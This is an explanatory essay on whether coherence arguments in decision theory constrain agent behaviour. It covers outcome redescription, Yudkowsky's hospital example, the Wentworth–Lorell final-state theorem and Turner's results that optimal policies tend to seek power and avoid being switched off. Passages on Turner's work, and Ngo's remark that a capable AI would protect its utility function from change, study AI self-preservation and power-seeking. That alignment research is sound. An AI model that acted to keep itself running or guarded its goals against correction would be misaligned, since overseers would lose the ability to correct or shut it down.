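Mamou's own view is that decision theorists don't have to solve this problem, because they assume someone already has. Savage required a description of the outcomes to include everything the agent cares about. When a textbook offers you bets on the color of a ball and lists only the money you could win, it assumes that you don't also enjoy seeing a red ball, since the description would otherwise be wrong.

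Maurice's decision can be described with three outcomes or with four, but the two descriptions can't both be right about what he cares about. His preferences are irrational if three outcomes cover everything, but not if he needs the fourth. The axioms apply to either description but don't determine which to use, so Mamou thinks we need a separate theory of how to represent a decision. If we used a single theory to evaluate both descriptions and choices, we could never tell a bad choice from a bad description.

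The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Most people preferred a program that would save 200 for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving no one. When the choice was between 400 people dying for certain and a 1/3 chance that nobody would die, most people gambled. The numbers of deaths are the same in both versions, but Mamou notes that these choices are inconsistent only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome for the person choosing.

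Herb is also a problem for this view. He cares which shares he is turning down, so a complete description of what matters to him has to include them. Once it does, his preferences no longer form a cycle. Filipović explains that this will keep happening because an agent's interests determine both what the outcomes are and how they rank. Someone who ranks the same thing high in one comparison and low in another probably has a reason, and that reason is enough to make it count as two different outcomes.

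Banning descriptions like "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which distinguish outcomes only by the other option, would not exclude every bad reason for splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes. Herb could still say that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, and think of this only when comparing Fiat with Volkswagen. This reason concerns the companies' countries and not just the options on offer, but it is no better. Mamou's separate theory might exclude it, but nobody has yet worked that theory out.

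The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory gives the same answers however finely we divide the possibilities, but Mamou concludes that it doesn't help us decide whether to count cowardice as part of an outcome. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of staying at home is an average of its cowardly and non-cowardly versions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose those versions are worth 0 and 10 and are equally likely, while Rome is worth 6 and mountaineering 4. Home is then worth 5, so the three holidays have a consistent order. But when Maurice actually chooses, he knows what he is turning down, so he knows which version of home he would get, and we still have to decide whether to include cowardice.

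### Giving up the finer descriptions

Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes in this way. Maurice staying at home would then be the same outcome, whatever he turned down. The past can still make two outcomes different, as long as the difference doesn't depend on what else was on offer. Filipović borrows an example from Dreier, in which $100 that you stole is a different outcome from $100 that someone gave you.

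One reason to prefer these coarser outcomes is that they are what people trade. Suppose Maurice has the ranking of four outcomes, holds a mountaineering ticket, and will pay $10 for any improvement. He pays $10 to swap the ticket for a trip to Rome, and another $10 to stay at home instead. Then the seller offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third $10 to go. He is back where he started with $30 less, even though his preferences are transitive.

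Broome thought this was unfair to Maurice. By making the last offer, the seller turns Maurice's pleasant evening at home into a cowardly one, which Broome compared to stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the seller doesn't trick Maurice or know anything Maurice doesn't. If transitive preferences over fine outcomes don't protect people from money pumps, money pumps can't be the reason to have them. Filipović had already used this point against Mamou in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023), arguing that Humeans must either accept Broome's conclusions or lose money pumps as an effective argument for the axioms.

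If outcomes are described coarsely, both Maurice and Herb have intransitive preferences. Filipović accepts this and gives up the idea that rationality always requires transitivity. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one he is offered and stop trading, so he never cycles through them. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Filipović adds that money pumps may be rare in practice. A review of more than 100 studies of people violating the axioms found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped.

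Herb could avoid the money pump in the same way, so we still need a reason to treat him differently from Maurice. Filipović suggests that intransitive preferences can be rational when people weigh two or more separate considerations, as Maurice does. Transitivity seems like it should apply to an investor who wants only a higher return. But Filipović presents this as a rough proposal and leaves open which rules suit which situations. Somebody would still have to decide where the axioms hold, because the axioms don't determine that, just as they don't determine whether to split "home" into separate outcomes.

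### Can we redescribe an agent that dislikes risk?

Transitivity isn't the only axiom that redescription can rescue. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that people can rationally violate independence because they care about risk. Her theory adds a function r, which measures how much weight a person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst case. For a gamble with three outcomes, ordered from worst to best, its value is

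u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂).

The person values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome, which they are sure to equal or beat, and adding each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2015) gives the example of Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². She values a coin flip between utilities of 0 and 100 at only 25, because r(1/2) = 1/4. The declining value of extra money can't explain her caution, because the utilities already account for it.

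Rhoda is indifferent between a coin flip that pays 100 or 0 and a sure thing worth 25. Suppose she instead has a half chance of winning 100, and otherwise gets either the coin flip or the sure thing. She now prefers the coin flip, because she values the resulting 3/4 chance of 100 and 1/4 chance of 0 at 56.25, but values an even chance of 25 or 100 at only 43.75. Independence requires her to remain indifferent, so no utility function over these prizes fits her preferences.

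In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Richard Pettigrew objects that when agents depart from expected utility theory, their preferences don't match their estimates of what their options are worth. Suppose Rhoda considers two bets on the same coin toss, one on heads and one on tails, each paying 100 or 0. An expected-utility maximizer values each bet at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the maximizer and 6,250 for Rhoda, whose estimates are worse either way. Buchak replies that Rhoda is ranking her options, not forecasting what they will pay, and that Rhoda cares more about errors when the result is bad.

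Pettigrew (2015) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility theory can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory allows if we redescribe the outcomes. Each outcome becomes a prize together with the gamble it came from, so winning 100 in one gamble is different from winning 100 in another. Pettigrew doesn't conclude that Rhoda's choices are irrational.

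Buchak had argued in her book that no redescription of this kind would work. If we describe the outcomes as finely as possible and put no limits on their utilities, we can attribute many different utility functions to Rhoda, and any probabilities we like. If we add enough limits to prevent this, we can't assign utilities consistently.

Her reply to Pettigrew includes a gamble with 30, 30 and 40 percent chances of prizes worth 3, 5 and 6. Rhoda values it at 3 + 0.49·2 + 0.16·1 = 4.14. Ordinary expected utility gives the same number if we multiply the values of the three prizes by 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their probability-weighted average is 4.14.

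In her book, Buchak had found a flaw in an earlier version of this method. Suppose the middle prize is two prizes, both worth 5, with chances of 20 and 10 percent. We can put either one lower in the order. One order gives the more likely prize a new utility of 6 and the less likely one 4.5, while the other gives them 5 and 6.5. Pettigrew avoids this by treating equally good prizes together, so both get 5.5. Buchak concedes that this answers her objection about consistency.

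But Buchak still thinks the new utilities don't describe Rhoda's preferences. The worst prize has a new utility of 5.1 and the best only 2.4, although Rhoda would rather have the best one for certain. Buchak admits this might not be a serious problem, since the new outcomes include the prize's probability and its place in the gamble. She is more worried that moving the zero point of the original scale, which should change nothing, changes the order of the new utilities.

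| Original utilities of the prizes | New utility of the worst | New utility of the middle | New utility of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 (everything 3 lower) | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 (everything 5 lower) | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same preferences between gambles, yet the best prize ranks last in the top row, second in the middle row and first in the bottom row. If there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks these outcomes, the new utilities can't be measuring it. According to Buchak, they mix how much Rhoda wants something with how she feels about risk. Buchak's own theory keeps these two attitudes separate.

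This objection is strong if utilities are supposed to measure something real about Rhoda, but weaker if they only summarize her choices, because nobody can offer her "the best prize from this gamble" apart from the gamble itself. Her preferences about such prizes are non-practical in Dreier's sense. Pettigrew's method also isn't empty in the way Herb's redescription is, because it works only for people whose choices fit Buchak's formula. But that restriction comes from the formula, and the expected-utility axioms add nothing to it.

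Rhoda violates independence if 100 is the same outcome whichever gamble it comes from, but not if the gamble is part of the outcome. Maurice's cycle likewise depends on whether "home" is one outcome or two. The axioms don't specify which differences between outcomes count, so consistency rules out nothing until someone decides.

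## The reply that coherence concerns particular outcomes

People who use coherence arguments can answer that they did specify which outcomes count. They began with something an agent wants, such as money or saved lives, and asked whether the agent could have had more of it. They can agree that every policy, even a twitching robot's, maximizes some function over histories, but consider this irrelevant because they weren't asking about that function.

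### The hospital administrator

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the argument with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves 100 on average. Yudkowsky assumes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts them all equally, and doesn't care about money.

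Suppose Robert buys the liver and turns down the other two options. He could have bought those two instead, saved 103 lives rather than one, and had $890,000 left over. To avoid every such mistake, he has to spend as if a life had a single price, buying whatever saves lives for less than that and rejecting the rest. An option too large for his remaining budget can be an exception. He doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, and nothing on offer falls in between, his choices fit any price in that range equally well.

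The rule restricts what Robert can do, and we could catch him breaking it by reading his accounts. But the restriction depends on what he wants, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that logic alone doesn't prove that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible. Robert might value one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds. We then couldn't criticize him just for saving fewer people in total, but only if he could have saved more people of one age without saving fewer of another.

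Yudkowsky makes the same point with an example about fruit. A trader starts with eight apples and one orange, swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then swaps one orange for two apples and another for three. The trader ends with five apples and one orange, and so has lost three apples and gained nothing, whatever an orange is worth in apples. This is a loss only to someone who wants apples and regards them as interchangeable, and Yudkowsky adds that people are free to prefer particular apples.

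He also considers someone who tries to escape by redescription. A switch has two positions, A and B, and is currently at A. Someone will flip a coin. On heads, you get nothing. On tails, you get $1 million for certain if the switch is at A, or a 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the flip, A offers a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so many people would pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the same people would rather have the certain million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A, where it started, and are two cents poorer.

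They could reply that they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that they may, but he doubts that a minute of comfort should outweigh millions of dollars or human lives, though he thinks it might outweigh a stuffed animal. This is sensible advice, but it is a judgment about what is worth caring about, like Broome's rule for when Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes.

### Goals as the starting point

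The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made the strongest case for this reading in a review of Shah's essay. Kosoy takes Yudkowsky to mean that an agent with goals must maximize expected utility, so expected utility theory is the right way to model it. Shah had argued against the reverse inference, from maximizing expected utility to having goals. Kosoy agrees that it fails, but doubts that Yudkowsky made it.

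On this reading, the theory is useful because agents with goals are the ones we most need to understand. Kosoy thinks they are the main source of danger from AI, and possibly also the most direct protection against it. But Kosoy concedes that we learn little from knowing that such agents maximize expected utility unless we also restrict the utility function. Kosoy also thinks the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions are a poor setting for studying goals, so the task would be to find better assumptions.

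Shah replied that his essay ignores Kosoy's reading on purpose. Whatever Yudkowsky meant, Shah added, readers were coming away with the impression that a theorem was enough to show that AI systems will have goals. (Yudkowsky has since argued that training makes AI systems care about outcomes, which is a different kind of evidence.)

Kosoy and Shah disagree less about the logic than about what Yudkowsky was trying to prove. Shah's essay, since retitled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, grants that the axioms become more interesting when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. He objects that utility functions over such states leave out some things we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system has one. Neither objection shows how much behavior the axioms would rule out if a system did have one.

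### A theorem about final states

In 2024 the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell answered with a short theorem, in a post indexed on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*. The theorem assumes a deterministic world that the agent can fully observe. At each time the agent takes an action, which together with the current state determines the next state. A policy specifies an action for every state at every time. Value depends only on the state at the last time, T, and v(s) is the value of ending in state s.

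The proof begins at the end and works backward. Let V(s, t) be the best final value the agent can still reach from state s at time t. At the end, V(s, T) = v(s). Before that,

V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach in one step.

A policy is optimal from every starting point if and only if each of its moves leads to a state with the highest available V.

Now take two states, x and y, from which the agent could move to either a or b, arriving at time t. Suppose the policy goes to a from x, but to b from y. If the policy is optimal, its choice at x requires V(a, t) ≥ V(b, t), and its choice at y requires V(b, t) ≥ V(a, t). Therefore

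V(a, t) = V(b, t).

An agent that follows the optimal policy from a finishes in some final state a\*, and from b it finishes in b\*. Because the policy is optimal, V(a, t) = v(a\*) and V(b, t) = v(b\*). Since V(a, t) = V(b, t), it follows that v(a\*) = v(b\*). So if a\* and b\* are different states, the inconsistent choice implies that they have the same value.

If one inconsistency forces a tie in value between a\* and b\*, and another forces a tie between b\* and c\*, then all three are equal. Choosing a\* when b\* was available, b\* when c\* was available, and c\* when a\* was available also makes all three equal. If ties connect every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. But then every policy is optimal, so calling this one optimal doesn't distinguish it from any other.

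The converse also holds. If the ties don't connect all the final states, the states fall into two or more groups, with ties only inside a group. No loop of choices runs between groups, since a loop would have merged them. We can rank the groups so that the policy never picks a lower one when a higher one is available, and use each group's rank as the value of its states. The policy is optimal for these values, which aren't all the same. So the theorem rules out exactly those policies whose inconsistencies tie all the final states together.

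Suppose the lamp robot from earlier, which can press a switch or leave it alone, always waits. When the lamp is dark, the robot could light it but doesn't, so dark must be at least as good as lit. When the lamp is lit, the same reasoning makes lit at least as good as dark. The two are tied, so the theorem rules this policy out. The theorem also rules out pressing every time, but it allows "press if dark, wait if lit".

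Wentworth and Lorell's example of a policy the theorem excludes is an agent that never changes anything. But someone might well build a robot to leave things as it found them. Whether the robot succeeds depends on both the final state and an earlier one, so its goal is about histories and can't be expressed as a function over final states.

The proof uses no trades or clever opponent. Wentworth and Lorell see this as an answer to people who say that coherence doesn't matter because nobody will really try to money-pump them. They also point out that the proof depends on giving no rewards before the end. If every step could have its own reward, a construction like Shah's would make any policy optimal. They compare this with an electric field. We can produce any field by placing charges wherever we like, but only certain fields are possible in a region with no charges. In the same way, coherence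 restricts an agent that steers toward something far off in time, but not one that gets what it wants from each movement.

But we can never show that an agent breaks the theorem's condition by watching it once. From a single starting state, a deterministic agent follows a single path, and that path is optimal if its final state is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. To find an inconsistency, we have to know what the agent would have done from other states.

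### How much the theorem rules out

Wentworth and Lorell don't estimate how many policies their theorem excludes, but we can count them in a simple case. Suppose the world has n states and the agent can get from any state to any other in one step. For the last step, the policy assigns one of n destinations to each of n states, so there are n^n possible last-step rules.

Every destination the rule uses must have the highest value, because the agent could have gone anywhere. If the rule leaves some state unused, giving that state a value of 0 and the others a value of 1 makes the rule optimal. If the rule sends each of the n states to a different destination, it uses every state, so all states must have equal value and the theorem excludes the rule. There are n! such rules, one for each ordering of the n states. Earlier steps make no difference, because the agent can reach a best final state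 from wherever it is before the last step.

If we require exactly one final state to be best, the agent must go to that state from everywhere. That leaves n possible rules, one for each state that could be best.

| States | Possible last-step rules | Excluded by the theorem | Allowed if exactly one state is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| 3 | 27 | 6 (22%) | 3 (11%) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 (3.8%) | 5 (0.16%) |
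| 10 | 10 billion | 3,628,800 (0.04%) | 10 (one in a billion) |

With ten states, the theorem as stated excludes almost no last-step rules, but it would exclude almost all of them if ties for first place were ruled out. The expected-utility axioms allow such ties. For example, an agent might want only to avoid one of the ten final states and be indifferent among the other nine. About 35 percent of all last-step rules would suit that agent. So anyone who thinks coherence over final states strongly restricts behavior is also assuming that the agent is picky about final states.

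The theorem constrains earlier steps more when the agent can't reach every state in one step. Suppose a corridor has eleven rooms, the agent starts in the first and has ten steps, and only the last room has any value. Then every step must be forward. Wentworth and Lorell have this kind of case in mind, where the agent's current actions depend on a distant goal. Here too, the restriction is strong because only one room has any value. If the first five rooms were equally good and the others worthless, the agent could spend most of its time wandering.

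Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy, mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. Random events would be easy to add, but the proof fails under partial observation, where the agent doesn't know exactly what state it is in. The proof gives each state a value at each time, and an agent can't choose the state with the highest value if it can't tell which state an action will lead to. The agent might also act to gain information, or store information in the world for later, as people do when they write themselves notes. Wentworth and Lorell expect the main lesson to hold in more realistic settings, but they haven't proved it.

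### Rewards for single steps

Reinforcement learning usually gives rewards along the way instead of only at the end. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express with rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no suitable reward.

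One of their examples has two states, left and right, and two actions. The designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable: action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. But then taking action 1 in both states is also optimal, which the designer wanted to prevent. Whether an action is acceptable depends on the action taken in the other state, and rewards for single steps can't depend on that. A utility function over histories can, just as it could for the task of always moving in one direction.

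*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward of this kind if and only if it consists of all policies that keep to a separate list of permitted actions for each state. In the two-state example, each state has three possible lists: action 1 only, action 2 only, or both. That makes nine expressible sets. But a designer could choose any of the 15 nonempty sets of the four deterministic policies as the acceptable ones, so six of those sets are impossible to express.

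The gap grows quickly. With four states and three actions, there are 2,401 combinations of lists but about 2.4 × 10^24 sets of deterministic policies that a designer might want.

Abel and colleagues also tried a looser standard, in which acceptable policies can have different values as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. Some tasks that no reward can capture under the stricter standard can be captured under this one. For example, a designer who wants to exclude only the policy that takes action 2 in both states can give action 2 a lower reward than action 1. They then generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward even under the looser standard, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

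These results limit what a designer can ask for, not how an agent can behave. Skalse and colleagues showed that any single policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward on states and actions. So knowing only that an agent maximizes some reward of this kind doesn't let us rule out any of those policies. To derive restrictions on behavior, we have to remove the rewards for actions, as Wentworth and Lorell do.

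Abel and colleagues left out rewards for whole histories partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that an agent may not be able to learn such rewards. This difficulty is a good reason for an engineer to choose a narrower domain, but it has nothing to do with avoiding dominated strategies.

### Ngo's two definitions

Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* begins by noting that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about an agent's preferences at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's argument is about behavior we could observe over time. Connecting the two requires a definition of coherence for a series of choices, and Ngo considers two.

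Under the trajectory-based definition, an outcome is the entire history of the universe. No series of choices can then be incoherent, for the reason Shah gave. Ngo concludes that Yudkowsky can't have this definition in mind, because Yudkowsky treats the traveler's round trip as incoherent.

Under the state-based definition, an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment, and each snapshot s has a fixed value r(s). The full utility of being in s also takes account of what can happen next:

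U(s) = r(s) + the expected U of the next state, if the agent takes the best action.

An agent is coherent if some function of this kind makes every action it has taken the best one available. By this definition, the round trip looks incoherent if the traveler could have stayed put. The payments matter because they show that the traveler prefers each next city to the current one. Without payments, an agent that valued every state equally could go in circles without making a mistake.

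Ngo has several objections to the state-based definition. One is that the coherence theorems don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and people's values do change. He gives this objection little weight, because a capable AI system would have good reason to protect its utility function from changes. He gives more weight to the objection that no theorem requires utility functions to be defined over states rather than trajectories, so we would need some other argument for thinking that advanced systems care only about states.

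The state-based definition also excludes ordinary goals, such as the author's hope for readers every year for a thousand years. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks people who follow moral rules, or who try to act as a virtuous person would, are also better described as caring about trajectories, and that almost everyone does this to some extent. Some proposals for safe AI also concern trajectories. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed building AI systems as services that use limited time and resources, and a snapshot of the world doesn't show how much a service has used.

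Ngo's last and most general objection is that the traveler who gets back to San Francisco isn't in quite the same state as before. They are slightly older, may be sunburned, and remember the trip, and the sun has moved. If any such difference counts as a new outcome, the traveler never faces the same choice twice, and the state-based definition is as empty as the trajectory-based one.

To learn something useful, an agent might leave a good place for a bad one and then come back. If we leave memories out of the description of a state, the agent ends in the same state it started in, and this sensible trip looks pointless.

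### Whether coarse descriptions are enough

The natural reply is that nobody describes the world in that much detail. Ngo agrees that if you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, people will take this as a sign of inconsistency, even though the second time you remember refusing. They don't count the memory as part of the outcome, just as they don't count the pattern of static on a television.

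Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made a similar reply about Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. He noticed that the theorem is trivial if the agent has only one possible starting state and each final state can come about in only one way, because any path is then the best way to reach its final state. The real world may be like this at the level of individual particles, because the laws of physics don't destroy information. A wish never to use your little finger again could in principle be a wish about the state of the world on January 1, 2050, specified by the speeds of an enormous number of air molecules.

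Byrnes regards this as a technicality. Different histories often lead to the same outcome, as far as anyone can measure. Someone who cares only about what a record book contains in 2050 can do whatever they like for 25 years, then break in and change the book. If nobody could alter the book, Byrnes would say that the person really cares about the history it records.

Although this makes the theorem usable, it doesn't fully answer Ngo. He grants that people group outcomes by the features they find important, but argues that no coherence theorem requires an AI system to group them in the same way, or stops it from giving great weight to television static.

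A coarse description is therefore a guess about what the agent cares about. If we guess that Robert cares only about the number of lives he saves, we can predict that he won't buy the liver while turning down the hygiene training. If he does, either he has made a mistake or we have misunderstood him, perhaps because he thinks children should come first. We can't tell which from the axioms, so we would have to ask him or look at his other decisions.

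Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor way to predict real-world behavior. He prefers to ask whether a system is goal-directed, which is openly a matter of judgment and doesn't rule out any of the goals people have. In a later note he said he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he still stood by the essay's overall argument.

### Agents that avoid dominated strategies without maximizing

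In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a separate objection that applies even if everyone agrees on the outcomes. He examined the theorems usually cited as proof that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, and argued that none of them proves this. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example. Money pumps are supposed to fill the gap, but they need further assumptions.

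Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function fits your preferences.

A money pump for such an agent would offer to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. The agent might accept both offers and lose a dollar. But it can protect itself by following the rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the album after the first swap. Since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album, the rule never makes it act against its preferences. Thornley shows that the rule works against every money pump for completeness,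 provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

Critics replied that arguments with assumptions can still be theorems. Shah gave a short proof that an agent can't have circular preferences if it states a price for every swap and nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof, but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky's essay is more careful than some of the claims based on it. In a footnote, he describes his demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

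*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, states the missing claim as the conjecture that every strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated. A strategy is dominated if another strategy does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. The follow-up gives a counterexample to the conjecture.

In the counterexample, someone has secretly chosen a whole number. You can refuse to play and get 0, or you can name a number. If you name the secret number, you get −1, and if you name any other number, you get +1. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number you name could be the secret one.

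But no expected-utility maximizer would refuse. Let g be how much better winning is than refusing, and l how much worse losing is. If you think the number you name has probability p of being the secret one, playing improves your expected utility by

(1 − p)·g − p·l = g − p·(g + l).

This is positive whenever p is less than g/(g + l). The probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so however terrible losing would be, some number has a probability below this threshold and is worth naming. No probabilities and utilities that rank the three results correctly therefore make refusing maximize expected utility, yet no other strategy is at least as good in every case. The same post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games that must end within a fixed number of turns.

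## What most utility functions recommend, by what they are about

Even if coherence rules out no behavior, it could still help us guess what an agent will do. If an agent would take the same action under most of the utility functions it might have, then learning that it maximizes one of them is a reason to expect that action. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent with coherent preferences over what it observes will probably try to stay in operation and keep its options open. But he concluded that if its preferences can also depend on its own actions, we learn nothing about its behavior from its coherence.

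### Shuffling the outcomes

An agent faces a screen with an on-off switch and three buttons. It chooses "off" or "on", then presses one button. After "off", the screen stays blank whatever the agent presses. After "on", the buttons bring up a circle, a square and a star.

If we record only what the agent observes, there are four possible histories: blank, circle, square and star. Suppose the agent gives them utilities of 9, 5, 2 and 1. It will choose "off", because it likes the blank screen best. Turner's method is to keep the four numbers and assign them to the histories in all 24 possible ways. The blank screen gets the 9 in six of these versions, and a picture gets it in the other 18, which therefore recommend "on".

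The count is the same for any four different utilities, so an agent that ranks the four histories in random order, without ties, favors "on" three times in four. If two or more histories tie for best, at least one of them is a picture, so "on" is always among the best choices.

If the history also records the agent's actions, pressing different buttons in front of a blank screen produces different histories. There are then six histories, three that begin with "off" and three that begin with "on". Under a random ranking, each is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so the favorite begins with "on" only half the time.

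We can get these counts without listing every version. Swapping the value of the blank screen with the value of one picture turns a version that recommends "off" into one that recommends "on". There are three pictures, so each version that recommends "off" has three counterparts that recommend "on". In general, if one action leads to a single history and another leads to N histories, at least N/(N + 1) of the shuffled versions rank the second action at least as high as the first.

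*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved theorems of this kind for Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning that lists an environment's states and where each action leads from each state. Turner later found, in conversation with John Wentworth, that the theorems don't need this model. They apply to any agent that assigns utilities to outcomes and picks the best lottery from a finite set, provided that relabeling outcomes can turn the lotteries available after one action into some of those available after another.

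Chess programs show a similar effect. A program typically looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and plays toward the best one it can force. When researchers replaced the scores with random numbers and made a program play against itself, the side that looked further ahead still won consistently. A move that leaves more moves available later can lead to more positions, so it has more chances of a high random score. Having many moves available is also an advantage in chess. A program that looks only one move ahead doesn't favor such moves, because it picks the next position at random.

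### Flipping pixels

In Turner's larger example, an agent watches a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterward affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps full control.

A dead agent can see only one observation history. An agent that flips the second pixel has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 remaining steps, which gives 10,000^49 = 10^196 histories. So for every utility function over observation histories, at least

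10^196 / (10^196 + 1)

of its shuffled versions rank flipping the second pixel at least as high as dying. Turner compares this with picking two atoms at random from the whole universe. Picking the same atom twice is about 10^117 times more likely than a random utility function recommending death.

The agent doesn't have to die for this to work. Suppose that flipping the first pixel merely limits it to two working pixels from then on. It can still produce 2^49, or about 5.6 × 10^14, histories, but the odds against choosing this are around 10^181 to one. (Turner's figure is 10^182, because he rounds 2^49 down to 10^14.)

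If histories also record actions, the effect vanishes. A dead agent still chooses pixels, although its choices do nothing, so each first move leads to 10^196 different histories. We can then swap the values of the histories that follow one move with those that follow the other. This pairs every version of the utility function that strictly prefers dying with one that strictly prefers the second pixel, so there are equal numbers of each. Turner concludes that the best behavior for a typical function of this kind looks like random twitching.

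For rewards on states, Turner shrinks the image to four pixels and assumes the agent stays forever in the last state it reaches. Its average reward per step then depends only on that state. Dying leads to one final state, and surviving can lead, by Turner's count, to any of the 2^4 = 16 possible images. At least 16/17 of the shuffled reward functions therefore favor survival.

| What the agent's utility function is about | Share of shuffled versions that favor survival, four-pixel image | Turner's description of the effect |
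|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | At least 4^49 / (4^49 + 1), where 4^49 is about 3 × 10^29 | Strong |
| Rewards on states | At least 16/17 | Moderate |
| Action-observation histories | 1/2, leaving out ties | Nonexistent |

The middle figure should be a little lower. If the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at each step, the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even, so only eight of the 16 images are possible at step 50, and the figure becomes 8/9. The order of the three domains stays the same, and Turner infers from that order that a random utility function over observation histories might be much more dangerous in a powerful agent than a random reward function.

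### From utility functions to preferences

These counts are of utility functions, but coherence is a condition on preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the two, and Turner shows that shuffling an agent's preferences shuffles its utility function in the same way. If an agent prefers the circle to the star and we swap the labels "circle" and "star" throughout its preferences, the new preferences are still coherent, and their utility function is the old one with those two values swapped. So if 18 of 24 shuffled utility functions recommend "on", 18 of 24 shuffled sets of coherent preferences do too.

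In the screen example, an agent that acts at random turns the screen on half the time. Suppose we learn that an agent has a coherent ranking of the four observation histories, and we consider all rankings equally likely. Our estimate of the probability that it turns the screen on then rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If its ranking is over the six action-observation histories, our estimate stays at 1/2. The agent is equally coherent in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which histories it ranks.

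This claim is more modest than the argument Shah attacked, which was meant to show that superintelligent systems must have goals. A quarter of the coherent rankings of observation histories still recommend "off", and an agent with one of those rankings isn't making a mistake.

### Adding a log of actions

Suppose the screen also shows which button the agent pressed last. The agent has the same choices as before, but pressing "off" can now lead to three different observation histories instead of one. A random ranking of observation histories then favors "on" only half the time. Turner points out that including the last action in the next observation turns one domain into the other.

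A critic raised the same problem for states in a discussion with Turner. If we add a log of past actions to the description of each state, two routes to the same place end in different states, and the map of the environment becomes a tree in which every state has equally many branches. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. With a log, and with rewards drawn independently for each state, every state has equal power. We could also describe one state as a million that look alike to us, and then going there would be optimal under most reward functions.

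Turner once accepted that the theorems therefore depend on a subjective choice of description. In *MDPs are not subjective*, he rejects this and argues that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the right description. He gives the example of a program that plays Pac-Man. If it receives only the current screen and its reward depends only on that screen, two routes to the same screen lead to the same state, and we can't choose to add a log to the description.

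This is a good answer for a system whose design we know, but we then learn the domain from the design, not from the agent's coherence. Under some designs, the effect also disappears. If an agent's states are the texts it has written so far, nothing that happens in the world changes how many texts are available to it, so most objectives over those texts give it no reason to gain resources.

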